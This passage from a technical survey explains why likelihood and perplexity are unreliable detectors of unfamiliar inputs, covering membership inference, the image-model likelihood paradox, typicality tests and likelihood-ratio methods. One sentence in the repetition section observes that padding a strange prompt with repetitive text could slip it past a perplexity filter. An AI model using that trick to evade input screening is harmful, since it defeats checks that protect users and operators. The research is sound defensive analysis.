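The researchers also found that subjects with lower perplexity were not more robust, and took this as a sign that adding more training text on a subject may not help. The evidence is thin. Questions on US history had low perplexity and a steep slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had high perplexity and a slope of only −0.20. But the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the probe's AUROC on electrical engineering was only 0.64 before any changes, which left little room for it to fall. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of model sizes for this last reason.

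### When the training text is secret

If a model's training corpus is secret, researchers can search a public one instead. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text to decide when other companies' models should search Wikipedia. With this method, Qwen2.5 32B answered 50.0% of the same multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.9% with the best competing method. GPT-5-chat answered 59.7% correctly, compared with 51.0%. They attribute these results to the large overlap between web corpora. A count of zero is weaker evidence here, because the secret corpus may contain text that the public one lacks.

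Other researchers try to infer from a model's predictions whether a particular text was in its training data. This is called pretraining-data detection, a form of membership inference. The simplest test uses perplexity, because training raises the probability of the texts in the corpus. A widely used refinement is Min-K%, which Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, define as the average log-probability of only the least likely k% of tokens:

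$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{|I_k(x)|}\sum_{t\in I_k(x)}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here I_k(x) is the set of positions of those tokens. With k = 20 and a text of ten tokens, the score is the average for the two least probable tokens. The assumption is that a text the model was not trained on will contain a few tokens with very low probability. Kwak and Kim's own method instead measures how far each token's probability falls below that of the most probable token at that position, and averages this gap over neighbouring positions.

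These tests work much better on some benchmarks than on others. WikiMIA uses the dates of Wikipedia pages about events to decide which pages could have been in the training data. Kwak and Kim's method reached an average AUROC of about 0.78 on this benchmark. MIMIR takes both its training and non-training texts from the same sources in the Pile. For Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, the same method reached only 0.52 on MIMIR's web pages, although it reached 0.74 on computer code. The WikiMIA results may therefore partly reflect how well the method distinguishes older articles from newer ones, which is a test of whether a text comes from a different distribution.

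Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, note that a text can have a high probability because the model was trained on it or because it is easy to predict from similar texts. They correct for the second cause by subtracting part of the model's average uncertainty about the next token from its average loss. Their method had the best average results of the eight they compared on WikiMIA, but with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of texts outside the training data, it found only 22% of the training texts.

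Even a perfect membership test would not show whether the training data constrain a prediction. If the data include a news article but not a reworded copy of it, the test should label the two texts differently, although the data may constrain the model's predictions equally well for both. Now suppose a single obituary in the corpus gives a real botanist's year of birth. The test should recognize the obituary, but one sentence barely affects the average loss, so two models that fit the corpus about equally well can still disagree about the year.

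## Image models that rated unfamiliar pictures as more likely

Likelihood seems to offer a way to flag strange inputs without access to the training text. Training raises the probability of the training data, and since probabilities add up to one, the probability of everything else should fall. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, measured how new an input was to judge whether a neural network's output could be trusted. The example was a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the rule that grew out of this work, which is to estimate the density of the training data and reject any input whose density is below a threshold. The threshold can be chosen, for instance, so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

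Researchers didn't have density models good enough to test this rule on complex data such as photographs until the 2010s. When they tested it, the rule failed badly because the models rated unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones.

### House numbers and handwritten digits

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns a picture into a vector of random-looking noise through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the model can compute the exact density of any picture. The team compared the densities of new CIFAR-10 photographs with those of house numbers from Google Street View (the SVHN dataset), which were not in the training data.

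They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by 3,072, the number of colour values in each picture (32 × 32 pixels with three values each). This measure is closely related to perplexity. A result of 3.46 bits means the model did about as well as if each colour value had been one of 11 equally likely options, and 2.39 bits corresponds to about five. They also ran the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

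| Glow trained on | Tested on new pictures from | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST (digits) | MNIST | 1.262 |

Lower values mean higher likelihood, so the model trained on photographs gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. The difference of 1.075 bits per colour value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A few odd pictures could not have caused the difference, because the whole distribution of scores shifted.

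Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. PixelCNN predicts colour values one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs it. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. But the effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

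Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights made almost no difference. This is a problem for detectors that look for disagreement between models, since all five can make the same mistake.

Pictures of a single uniform colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Making photographs greyer also raised their likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its colour values have roughly the same average but vary less. They derived this from a rough approximation of the density near the average picture. For a simplified version of Glow, the approximation predicts that house numbers will receive higher likelihoods than photographs, whatever weights the model learns.

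### Entropy plus divergence

A more general explanation starts from what an average likelihood measures. Suppose the test pictures come from a distribution q and the model's distribution is p. The average negative log-likelihood can be split in two by adding and subtracting log q(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{1}{q(x)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

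H(q) is the entropy of the test pictures, the loss that would remain even with a perfect model of q. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using p instead, and only this term measures how well the pictures fit the model. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

If the model is perfect, so that p equals the training distribution r, new pictures from r have an average negative log-likelihood of H(r), and pictures from q have one of H(q) + KL(q‖r). The model therefore rates the unfamiliar pictures as more likely on average whenever H(q) is lower than H(r) by more than KL(q‖r). *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this to explain why models trained on photographs rate house numbers as more likely, but not the reverse. House numbers are simpler than photographs, so their entropy is lower.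 The same is true of digits compared with clothing.

They did not measure the two terms, because entropy is very hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions, but the table above gives a bound. The model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new ones, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The model trained on photographs needed 2.389 bits, so at least 0.33 bits is divergence, or about 1,000 bits per picture. The photograph model therefore fits house numbers badly, but the difference in entropy between house numbers and photographs is large enough to hide this.

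The equation concerns averages, but a detector has to judge single pictures. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that failure on average can become failure on almost every picture if the average gap in log-likelihood is large compared with its spread. For example, a random unfamiliar picture might be paired with a random familiar one, and the familiar picture's log-likelihood subtracted from the unfamiliar one's. If the mean of this difference is five times its standard deviation, then by Chebyshev's inequality the unfamiliar picture has the higher likelihood in at least 96% of pairs. A detector that flags low likelihoods would then have an AUROC of at most 0.04, far worse than guessing.

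### A biased coin and the typicality test

The same thing happens with a coin that lands on heads 90% of the time, where the exact probabilities are known, so model error can't be the cause. In 100 tosses, each head adds 0.152 bits to the sequence's negative log-probability and each tail adds 3.32 bits. An all-heads sequence totals 15.2 bits, while a sequence with the expected ten tails totals 46.9 bits. All heads is the most probable sequence, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Sequences with exactly ten tails are individually much less probable, but there are 17 trillion of them, and together they make up 13% of all results.

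Someone who receives one all-heads sequence after another can be practically certain that the sequences do not come from this coin, which would produce two such sequences in a row about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Yet a detector that rejects improbable sequences would pass every one of them. In the equation, a source that always produces heads has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 15.2 bits, so its total is well below the coin's own 46.9 bits.

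In high-dimensional data, samples may almost never fall near the point of highest density. If 3,072 numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where they are all zero, but almost every draw lies about 55 units from that point. The region that contains nearly all the draws is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that pictures of house numbers have a high density under the photograph model but lie outside its typical set. This would also explain why the model never generates them.

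Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, the team drew many batches from ordinary data that they had kept out of training and chose a value that 99% of these batches stayed below.

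With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged all batches of ten house-number pictures and only 1% of batches of ordinary photographs. With batches of two, it flagged 42% of the house-number batches. For the model trained on clothing, it flagged 14% of pairs of digits and all batches of ten digits.

The coin example also shows why batches help. Suppose a second coin lands on heads 95% of the time. In 100 tosses it gives about five tails, which is unremarkable because the first coin gives five or fewer about 6% of the time. But ten such sequences together have about 50 tails, while the first coin would give about 100, a difference of more than five standard deviations. However, combining inputs works only if they come from the same source, and the prompts that reach a language model usually come from many different people.

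Larger batches do not help if the familiar and unfamiliar data have the same average likelihood. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters from the NotMNIST dataset almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. Glow trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10 photographs. In the coin example, a source that always produces ten tails followed by 90 heads would pass the test every time, because each of its sequences has a negative log-likelihood of exactly 46.9 bits.

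A better test would look at the order of the tosses as well as their number. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) does something similar with pictures, using a modern flow model to turn a picture back into noise. For a familiar picture, the 3,072 numbers in that noise should look like independent draws from a normal distribution. One statistic tests whether the numbers have the right overall distribution, and another tests for regular patterns in their sequence. A single picture supplies thousands of observations, so the test doesn't need a batch. Familiar pictures alone are enough to set a threshold with a known false positive rate.

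In their tests between datasets, this method did better than likelihood and the typicality test. But they warn that such comparisons can be misleading. One earlier detector separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller pictures, which made them blurry. When they shrank the larger pictures instead, the AUROC was 0.502.

### Subtracting the complexity of the picture

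One remedy for simple pictures scoring too well is to measure how simple each picture is and correct for it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) did this with file compression in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. A lossless compressor such as PNG stores a plain picture in few bits and a detailed one in many. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with compressed size, so the compressor alone would have ranked the pictures almost as the trained models did.

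One controlled test averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole picture had one colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

A high score means that a general-purpose compressor compresses the picture well compared with the trained model, which suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. One can treat the compressor as another probability model that gives each picture a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed size. The score is then a likelihood ratio, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy H(q) cancels out of the average of such a ratio.

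These are the AUROCs for telling other datasets apart from CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
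| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works very well when the unfamiliar pictures are much simpler than the training data, but does little when they are about as complex. Even the modest figures for Glow are somewhat inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar pictures with the ones used in training. New CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618 on the same comparison, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may come from detecting whether a picture was in the training set.

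In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found that a version of the correction barely changed how models ranked pictures within CIFAR-10, with simple pictures still first. The corrected Glow scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the uncorrected scores of PixelCNN++. This is not quite a fair test of the original method, because they used JPEG, which discards detail and so measures complexity differently from lossless compression. But the result is consistent with the table, since a method can separate house numbers from photographs and still be poor at comparing photographs with each other.

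*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes a newer method that adds more noise to a picture the less it resembles a stored set of familiar ones. The noise raises the picture's entropy and lowers its likelihood. Kim found that the method still works if the flow model receives only meaningless noise instead of the picture. This suggests that the method's success depends much on the comparison with the stored pictures and relatively little on the model's knowledge of photographs.

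### Would a perfect model make the same mistake?

Researchers disagree about whether better models would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that they would not, because a density depends on the units in which the data are recorded. Probability density is probability per unit of volume. If a reversible function f stretches the space around a point, the density there falls in proportion:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

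For example, suppose the brightness of a pixel is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the density is the same everywhere. If a camera stores the square of the brightness instead, a pixel of brightness 0.1 has nine times the density of a pixel of brightness 0.9. If it stores the square root, the pixel of brightness 0.9 has three times the density of the other. Each version can be computed exactly from the others, but a density threshold would reject different pixels in each.

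Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can rank inputs by density in any order. Another can make the density the same everywhere, so that neither the density threshold nor the typicality test can identify outliers. They concede that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector. But camera settings and image resizing are similarly arbitrary choices, and nobody makes them with outlier detection in mind. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out.

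Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. They think it reasonable to assume that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a picture of a house number. A perfect model would then give such pictures a density of zero, which no change of coordinates can raise. In the equation above, the divergence would be infinite and would outweigh any difference in entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point and say that poor model fit may be part of the explanation.

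The error can be small. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million possible familiar pictures, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If a model moves slightly more than 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar pictures, each of them becomes more likely than any familiar one. The model would still generate a familiar picture about 99% of the time, and its loss would be only about 0.01 higher than a perfect model's. With only 100 unfamiliar pictures, moving about 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the loss would rise by about 0.0001.

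Such errors are most likely to inflate the ratings of simple pictures, because there are far fewer ways to make a smooth picture than a textured one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) makes a similar argument for continuous data. Simple pictures vary in only a few directions, so a model can give them a very high density even though the region around them contains almost no probability.

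The training loss therefore barely constrains the likelihood a model gives to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training a PixelCNN++ model with an extra penalty for giving unfamiliar pictures a high likelihood. The model learned to rate them low and still gave familiar pictures high likelihoods. Without such a penalty, training still seems to produce the same rating of house numbers every time, as it did with the five Glow models.

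The tendency to rate simple pictures as more likely may come from the networks themselves. Lu and colleagues trained models on a single CIFAR-10 photograph, chosen because other models had given it the lowest density. The new models still ranked simple pictures above complex ones. The rank correlation with the model trained on the full dataset was 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, which predicts pictures piece by piece as a language model predicts text. This ranking is very unlikely to have come from the training data.

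Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is well calibrated, because the typical set and the region of high density can differ. For example, if a coin is biased toward heads, all heads is the most likely single sequence, but a typical long sequence includes some tails. Zhang and colleagues reply that the typical set is an arbitrary standard. Replacing one sequence in the set that has the expected number of tails with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so size and probability can't be the reason for excluding all heads.

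Whether a perfect model of photographs would fail depends on whether house numbers have exactly zero probability in the true distribution, which Zhang and colleagues admit no one can test. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the probability is zero, since adding even a trace of normally distributed noise to the photographs would make every picture possible. For existing models, the evidence for estimation error is strong. The entropy equation holds either way and explains why the errors matter most for simple pictures.

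### No detector works against every kind of outlier

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on this dispute. Any detector that reduces an input to a single score does no better than chance on some unfamiliar sources, provided that different inputs can share a score. This is true even if the detector has a perfect model of the familiar data.

Suppose someone tosses the coin 100 times, then writes down all the tails followed by all the heads. The sorted sequences are obviously not ordinary coin tosses, but each has the same number of tails as the original and therefore the same probability. Any detector based only on probability gives the two sources the same distribution of scores, so its AUROC is 0.5, and larger batches do not help. A detector that checks the order of the tosses would catch this source, but someone could construct another source that it misses.

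Anyone who claims that one detector is better than another needs to say which outliers the detectors are supposed to catch. Subtracting the compressed size assumes that outliers will be easy to compress relative to how well the model predicts them. That assumption was right for images of house numbers but of little use for photographs of other objects.

### From pictures to text

Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates does not apply directly to language models because text is discrete. A string has a probability rather than a density, and storing it in a different format does not change that probability. However, the probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices about what counts as the same text. For example, a developer can treat two spellings of a word as different strings or convert both to one.

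The equation for entropy and divergence holds for strings as it does for pictures. Text with low entropy, such as a list that repeats the same entry, can therefore get a lower perplexity than new text of the kind the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern in language models, which gave high likelihoods to repetitive strings with little meaning. The argument about small errors also applies to text.

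Text adds another difficulty because people can say the same thing in many ways, and the model has to divide the probability among them. Suppose two requests are equally common, but one has a single fixed wording and the other has 1,000 equally common wordings. Each wording of the second request is a thousand times less probable than the wording of the first, so its negative log-probability is about 10 bits higher. A detector that flags improbable strings would rate the second request as more unusual, even though both are equally common.

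## Perplexity as a detector of unfamiliar text

Perplexity is the easiest detector to run on a language model. It is calculated from the average log probability of the prompt's tokens, which takes one pass through the model and requires no extra training or access to the training text. But low-entropy text can get a low perplexity no matter how unfamiliar it is, so how well the method works depends on what makes a text unfamiliar.

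### Changes of style and changes of topic

The most systematic test on text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, dates from 2021 and uses models that are now very old. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 (continued its training) on one dataset alone, then used its perplexity to separate new examples of that dataset from examples of another. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of about the same size, to classify the first dataset, and used its confidence, the highest probability it gave to any label, which should be low for unfamiliar inputs.

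The features of an input can be divided into two groups. Semantic features help to predict the label, such as the word "best" when a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. Background features are independent of the label, such as whether the review is about a movie or a book. A background shift changes the style or domain, while a semantic shift introduces new classes, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher.

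If the semantic part s and the background part b of an input are independent, the probability of label y is

$$p(y\mid s,b)\propto p(s\mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y)\propto p(s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on the background. The likelihood of the whole input, p(s)p(b), depends on both parts, so a change in one can mask a change in the other.

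The results mostly fit this account. These are the AUROCs for five of the 14 pairs of datasets:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from movie reviews) | IMDB (whole movie reviews) | background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
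| Five categories of HuffPost news | The other 36 categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | The other ten classes | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, and confidence did better on both pairs with a semantic shift. Two pairs are not many, but a controlled experiment gave similar results. When Arora and colleagues appended longer passages of unrelated text to movie reviews, perplexity became better at telling the two sources of added text apart. When they moved more news categories from the familiar set to the unfamiliar one, confidence became a better detector.

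Formatting alone probably explains part of the 0.979, because SST-2 is in lower case with spaces before the punctuation marks. A detector with a middling AUROC can also be useless. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, perplexity wrongly flagged 9% of the familiar ones for SST-2 against IMDB, but 70% for IMDB against Yelp and 88.5% for the news categories. Flagging the Yelp reviews may not be useful anyway, since the classifier trained on SST-2 does as well on them as on movie reviews.

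### Repetition makes text look familiar

Arora and colleagues also tested both detectors on challenge sets, which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. Most were variations on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first implies the second.

| Change from ordinary MNLI pairs | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences that reuse the same words (HANS) | 0.983 | 0.550 |
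| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Spelling errors in one word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Questions of numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| Second sentence swaps in an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Apart from perplexity on HANS and confidence on numerical reasoning, these scores are poor. A simple word-counting classifier trained on labelled examples of each set scored at least 0.97 on all of them, so the sets are not hard to recognize. Perplexity's worst scores are far below 0.5, which means that the altered pairs looked more familiar by this measure than the ordinary ones.

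Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again. Suppose a text has 30 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, for a perplexity of 20. Adding 20 repetitive tokens that average only 0.5 lowers the overall average to 2 and the perplexity to 7.4, so the text looks more ordinary even though the addition is odd. In the antonym set, the second sentence copies nearly all of the first, so half of each example is easy to predict. Padding a strange prompt with repetition could therefore get it past a perplexity filter.

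Low perplexity in DNA models can also reflect repetitive or simple sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested whether low perplexity identifies generated sequences copied from the training data. None of the lowest-perplexity continuations from 27 runs had a long match with the training data, and 26 of them failed at least one check for repetitive or overly simple sequences. The continuations that did match had a higher median perplexity (1.079) than the rest (1.008).

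### Length, and what the average hides

The probability of a whole text depends mostly on its length. A 200-token movie review with an average negative log-probability of 3 per token has a total of 600. A bizarre 20-token sentence that averages 5 has a total of 100, so the model assigns it a probability e^500 times higher than the review's. When Arora and colleagues used whole-text probability to separate IMDB reviews from the much shorter SST-2 sentences, the AUROC was close to 0, compared with 0.969 for perplexity.

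Other kinds of detector can also respond to length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores based on the internal activations of Qwen3-0.6B. One of them separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.530, close to chance. Matching also changes which messages are in the test, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length exactly, but a score that detected much besides length should have stayed well above chance.

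Averaging per token removes most of the dependence on length, but it also means that a single unlikely token has little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. If a prompt has a perplexity of 10 and one token of probability 0.1 is replaced with one of probability 0.000001, the perplexity rises to 32 in a ten-token prompt but only to 10.2 in a 500-token prompt. No sensible threshold would catch the second change, even though the replaced token may be the name or number on which the answer depends.

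*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers with the usual ways of encoding position. If a model can confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string of bits, there must also be strings that it fails to copy even though the perplexity of the correct answer is almost as low. This happens because changing one bit in a very long prompt barely changes the model's output, so the model still repeats the familiar string. As the string gets longer, the loss from the model's few errors, divided by the length, shrinks towards zero.

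An experiment with Google's Gemma 3 4B tested this by comparing a string of 0s with a string of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the two perplexities moved closer together. The curves were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. The experiment measured the perplexity of the answer, but the calculation is the same for a prompt.

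### Subtracting a background model

One can detect unfamiliar text by checking whether it is more probable under the model than under a second model that captures only the general features of such texts, rather than by using the first model's probability alone. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for identifying bacteria from DNA. A classifier trained on known bacteria is often given DNA from unknown ones and may mislabel it with high confidence.

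One study trained a model on sequences of 250 DNA letters from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, but different classes can have the same share. A sequence from an unknown class could therefore get a high likelihood just by having a similar share of G and C to the training sequences.

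Ren and colleagues assume, as Arora and colleagues later did, that an input consists of independent background and semantic parts. If p is the main model and p₀ the background model, then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=\log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}+\log\frac{p(s)}{p_0(s)}\approx\log\frac{p(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

The approximation holds if both models predict the background about equally well. The team trained such a background model by taking a copy of the main model and training it on the same DNA with some of the letters randomly changed, usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy the longer patterns that characterize a class of bacteria but leave the broad statistics largely intact.

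The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the unknown bacteria, the share of known ones wrongly flagged fell from 66% to 47%, still far too high for a medical test. To choose the amount of noise, the team also used other unfamiliar bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016.

The gain was much larger on images. For a model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The likelihood had mostly reflected how many black pixels surrounded the object, and both models predict those pixels easily.

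### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base

Language-model developers often have a background model already. When they fine-tune a general model on, say, legal documents, the original is a model of text in general. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, subtract its log-probability from that of the fine-tuned model. Here is how that could work for two texts, with made-up numbers:

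| | Contract clause | Remark about the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 40 | 20 |
| Log-probability, fine-tuned model | −90 | −35 |
| Log-probability, base model | −120 | −30 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned model | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned minus base | +30 | −5 |

The remark about the weather has a higher probability and a lower perplexity than the clause because its wording is simple, so either score would rank it as the more familiar text. But fine-tuning on legal documents made the clause much easier to predict and the remark slightly harder, so the difference between the two models' scores correctly ranks the clause as more familiar.

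Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on several datasets. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Fine-tuned on | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | two kinds of request left out of training | 0.912 | 0.993 |
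| CLINC150 (requests of 150 kinds) | requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SMS (ordinary text messages) | spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row makes the improvement look bigger than it is. The baseline is the likelihood of the whole text, and newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so perplexity, which adjusts for length, would have been a fairer baseline. Length may also have contributed to the perfect score, because the ratio is summed over tokens and a long post can build up a large advantage for the fine-tuned model. The gains on SNIPS and CLINC150 are more convincing because the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones.

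If the distribution of the unfamiliar texts were known, the ratio of the two probabilities would be the best possible test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Since it isn't known, any background model is a guess at it. Using a general language model assumes that unfamiliar inputs will be normal human language from some other domain. That assumption fits less well for text messages, where the method did worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which the base model also assigns low probability.

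The method failed more badly with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues used the ratio on the question alone to pick out general questions from two collections, the AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.21. They attribute this to the questions being short and uninformative. Length again seems to explain much of the failure. In their examples, the base model's log-probability was 73.6 higher than MetaMath's for a 52-word arithmetic problem and 12.0 higher for an eight-word question about nuclear power plants. The difference per word is almost the same, at 1.4 and 1.5.

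Having MetaMath answer the question and then computing the ratio for the answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.75. MetaMath tends to answer general questions with pointless calculations or endless repetition. However, this check requires generating an answer first.

A test on a related task, detecting AI-written text, supports the subtraction. In that task, low perplexity is treated as a sign of AI writing, so formal human prose can be wrongly flagged because it is predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that comparing the score with that of a model tuned on human writing raised the AUROC against New York Times text from 0.838 to 0.992. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best weighting of the two models.

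Using a fine-tuned model without subtracting anything has another drawback, because its base model may have been trained on text much like the text it is supposed to flag. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with that of the same network trained from scratch on only the familiar text. The network trained from scratch had the higher AUROC in all 13 tests. When the familiar text was newsgroup posts about politics, for example, it reached 0.875 and the fine-tuned model reached 0.754. Wu and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model had already been trained on some of the unfamiliar text or text like it.

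### A model of the whole web has nothing broader to subtract

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base isolates what fine-tuning changed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to identify which texts a developer used for fine-tuning. This comparison cannot be used to tell whether a prompt is unfamiliar to the base model. That would require a background model trained on text broader than web text, as web text is broader than legal documents, and no such text exists.

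One could use a uniform distribution over strings, but for prompts of the same length this gives the same ranking as likelihood alone. Another option is to follow Ren and colleagues and train a second model on a corrupted version of the web. That would require pretraining twice, and the choice of corruption would again be a guess about what unfamiliar prompts look like. Researchers who test whether a text was in a model's pretraining data have the same difficulty. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that the strongest tests need several newly trained reference models, and that training even one is often too expensive. Tests without reference models often do no better than guessing.

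For general-purpose models, researchers therefore mostly use plain perplexity. Haller and colleagues chose it partly because Gonen and colleagues had found that models do worse on prompts with higher perplexity. Plain perplexity is an erratic detector, however. For a small model trained on the Pile, Hofmann and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.99, depending on where the unfamiliar text came from.

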